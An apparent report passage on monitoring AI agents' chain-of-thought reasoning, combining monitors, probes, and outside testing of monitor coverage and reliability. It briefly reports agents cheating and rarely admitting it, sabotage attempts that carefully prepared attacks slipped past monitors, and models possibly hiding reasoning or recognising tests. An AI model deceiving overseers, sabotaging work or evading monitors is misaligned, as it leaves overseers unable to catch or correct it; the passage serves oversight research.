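Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described this kind of monitoring as promising but fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and it remains promising. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, which agrees with the later tests, where models had the most trouble controlling their reasoning when it was long. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide essential reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Mowshowitz replies that a model may also benefit from writing down things that are useful but not incriminating, so a monitor may miss a problem even if the model needs to write out its reasoning.

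Observers can sometimes obtain more text by asking the model follow-up questions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 findings, showed that researchers can improve monitoring by giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's answers to such questions. In the case of the deleted file, the company could ask the agent why the spreadsheet was no longer needed. The auditor should treat the answer as a lead and check it against the backup, because models rarely admitted to cheating in AISI's tests.

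Two imperfect monitors can also cover for each other. Suppose one monitor reads the reasoning and catches a share $r_C$ of bad runs, while another reads the actions and catches a share $r_A$. If the company reviews every run that either one flags, the combined recall $r$ satisfies

$$\max(r_A,r_C)\;\le\; r\;\le\;\min(1,\,r_A+r_C).$$

If the reasoning monitor has recall $r_C=0.80$ and the action monitor has recall $r_A=0.70$, their combined recall is at least 80%, and it is 94% if they miss runs independently. If $r_C$ falls to 0.11, the combined recall is still at least 70%, but it is only about 73% with independent misses. The action monitor therefore limits the drop, but the company loses most of the recall that the reasoning monitor had added. The company also has to review more false alarms than it would with one monitor. The lower limit on recall does not apply to a single judge that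 reads both the reasoning and the actions, because innocent-looking reasoning might lead it to dismiss actions that it would have found suspicious on their own.

Probes could provide a third source of evidence. Taylor cites Kramár and colleagues (2026) as an example of developers starting to use simple linear probes in some products. More advanced methods for reading a model's internals are still experimental, and *Loss of Oversight* does not consider them mature enough to replace evidence that observers may lose elsewhere. A probe is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the other monitors, so researchers should test it on the runs that those monitors miss.

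Developers can also try to preserve the evidence that reasoning text provides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies publish measurements of monitorability and, other things being equal, avoid training models to produce reasoning that "looks nice". Such training might teach a model to write more acceptable reasons without behaving any better. OpenAI says it avoids strong training pressure on the chain of thought, has released its test data and code, and will keep reporting monitorability as long as this remains an important part of its safety strategy.

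*Loss of Oversight* also recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence entirely out of training, as an independent check. They should keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and store enough of the record to reproduce worrying behaviour. They should also state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. Otherwise, a company may keep relying on a safety argument that was sound only for an earlier model.

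If text-based reasoning turns out to be slower or less capable than the alternatives, a company that adopts these measures may fall behind one that does not. Mowshowitz fears such a "race to the bottom". The experts' disagreement about future architectures is therefore partly about what competitors will do.

### Testing monitors from outside

Nearly all the evidence on how well a company's monitors work comes from the company itself. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders test developers' claims about their monitors' coverage (which activity they see), capability (how much misbehaviour they catch) and trustworthiness (whether people can rely on their reports).

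A high coverage percentage can mislead because it may apply to only some of a company's agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a cybersecurity test. An outside tester could start harmless, labelled runs in every part of the company where agents work and check whether each one appears in the monitor's records. If the tester places 300 such runs at random and the monitor records all of them, it probably covers at least 99% of the places sampled. This result doesn't apply to places missing from the tester's list.

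The result of a capability test depends on how hard the tester tries. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that, in an AISI study, a retired monitor built on GPT-5.4 missed 0.2–0.5% of successful sabotage attempts under standard conditions but 23% when researchers prepared the attempts more carefully. A company that published only the standard result would have greatly overstated its monitor's reliability.

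Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic in which Apollo looked for weaknesses in "auto mode", a feature that decides whether to allow or block a coding agent's next action. The pilot was meant to develop methods and working practices for such tests, so it is better evidence that a company and an outside tester can cooperate than of how safe auto mode is.

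Testing whether a monitor is trustworthy is harder, because the monitor is often a language model itself. It may share the agent's blind spots or run on the same model, as in part of the Hugging Face investigation. A tester could insert trajectories with known violations, including some produced by the monitor's own model, and compare the monitor's verdicts with those of human reviewers and unrelated models. A monitor that is noticeably more lenient towards its own model should not be the only one used.

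Outsiders can also examine a company's reasoning. A researcher at Redwood Research agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, but found the experimental evidence fairly weak. The model may often have recognised that it was being tested, and may not have shown its full ability to evade monitoring.

All these checks require information that companies usually keep private. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. They also warn that when a company introduces a new model, its monitor may still apply rules written for the old one. Outsiders would therefore have to repeat their tests with each new model, and may have little time to do so. Before Astra's release,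 AISI estimated how much mathematics the model could do without written reasoning, but could not finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.
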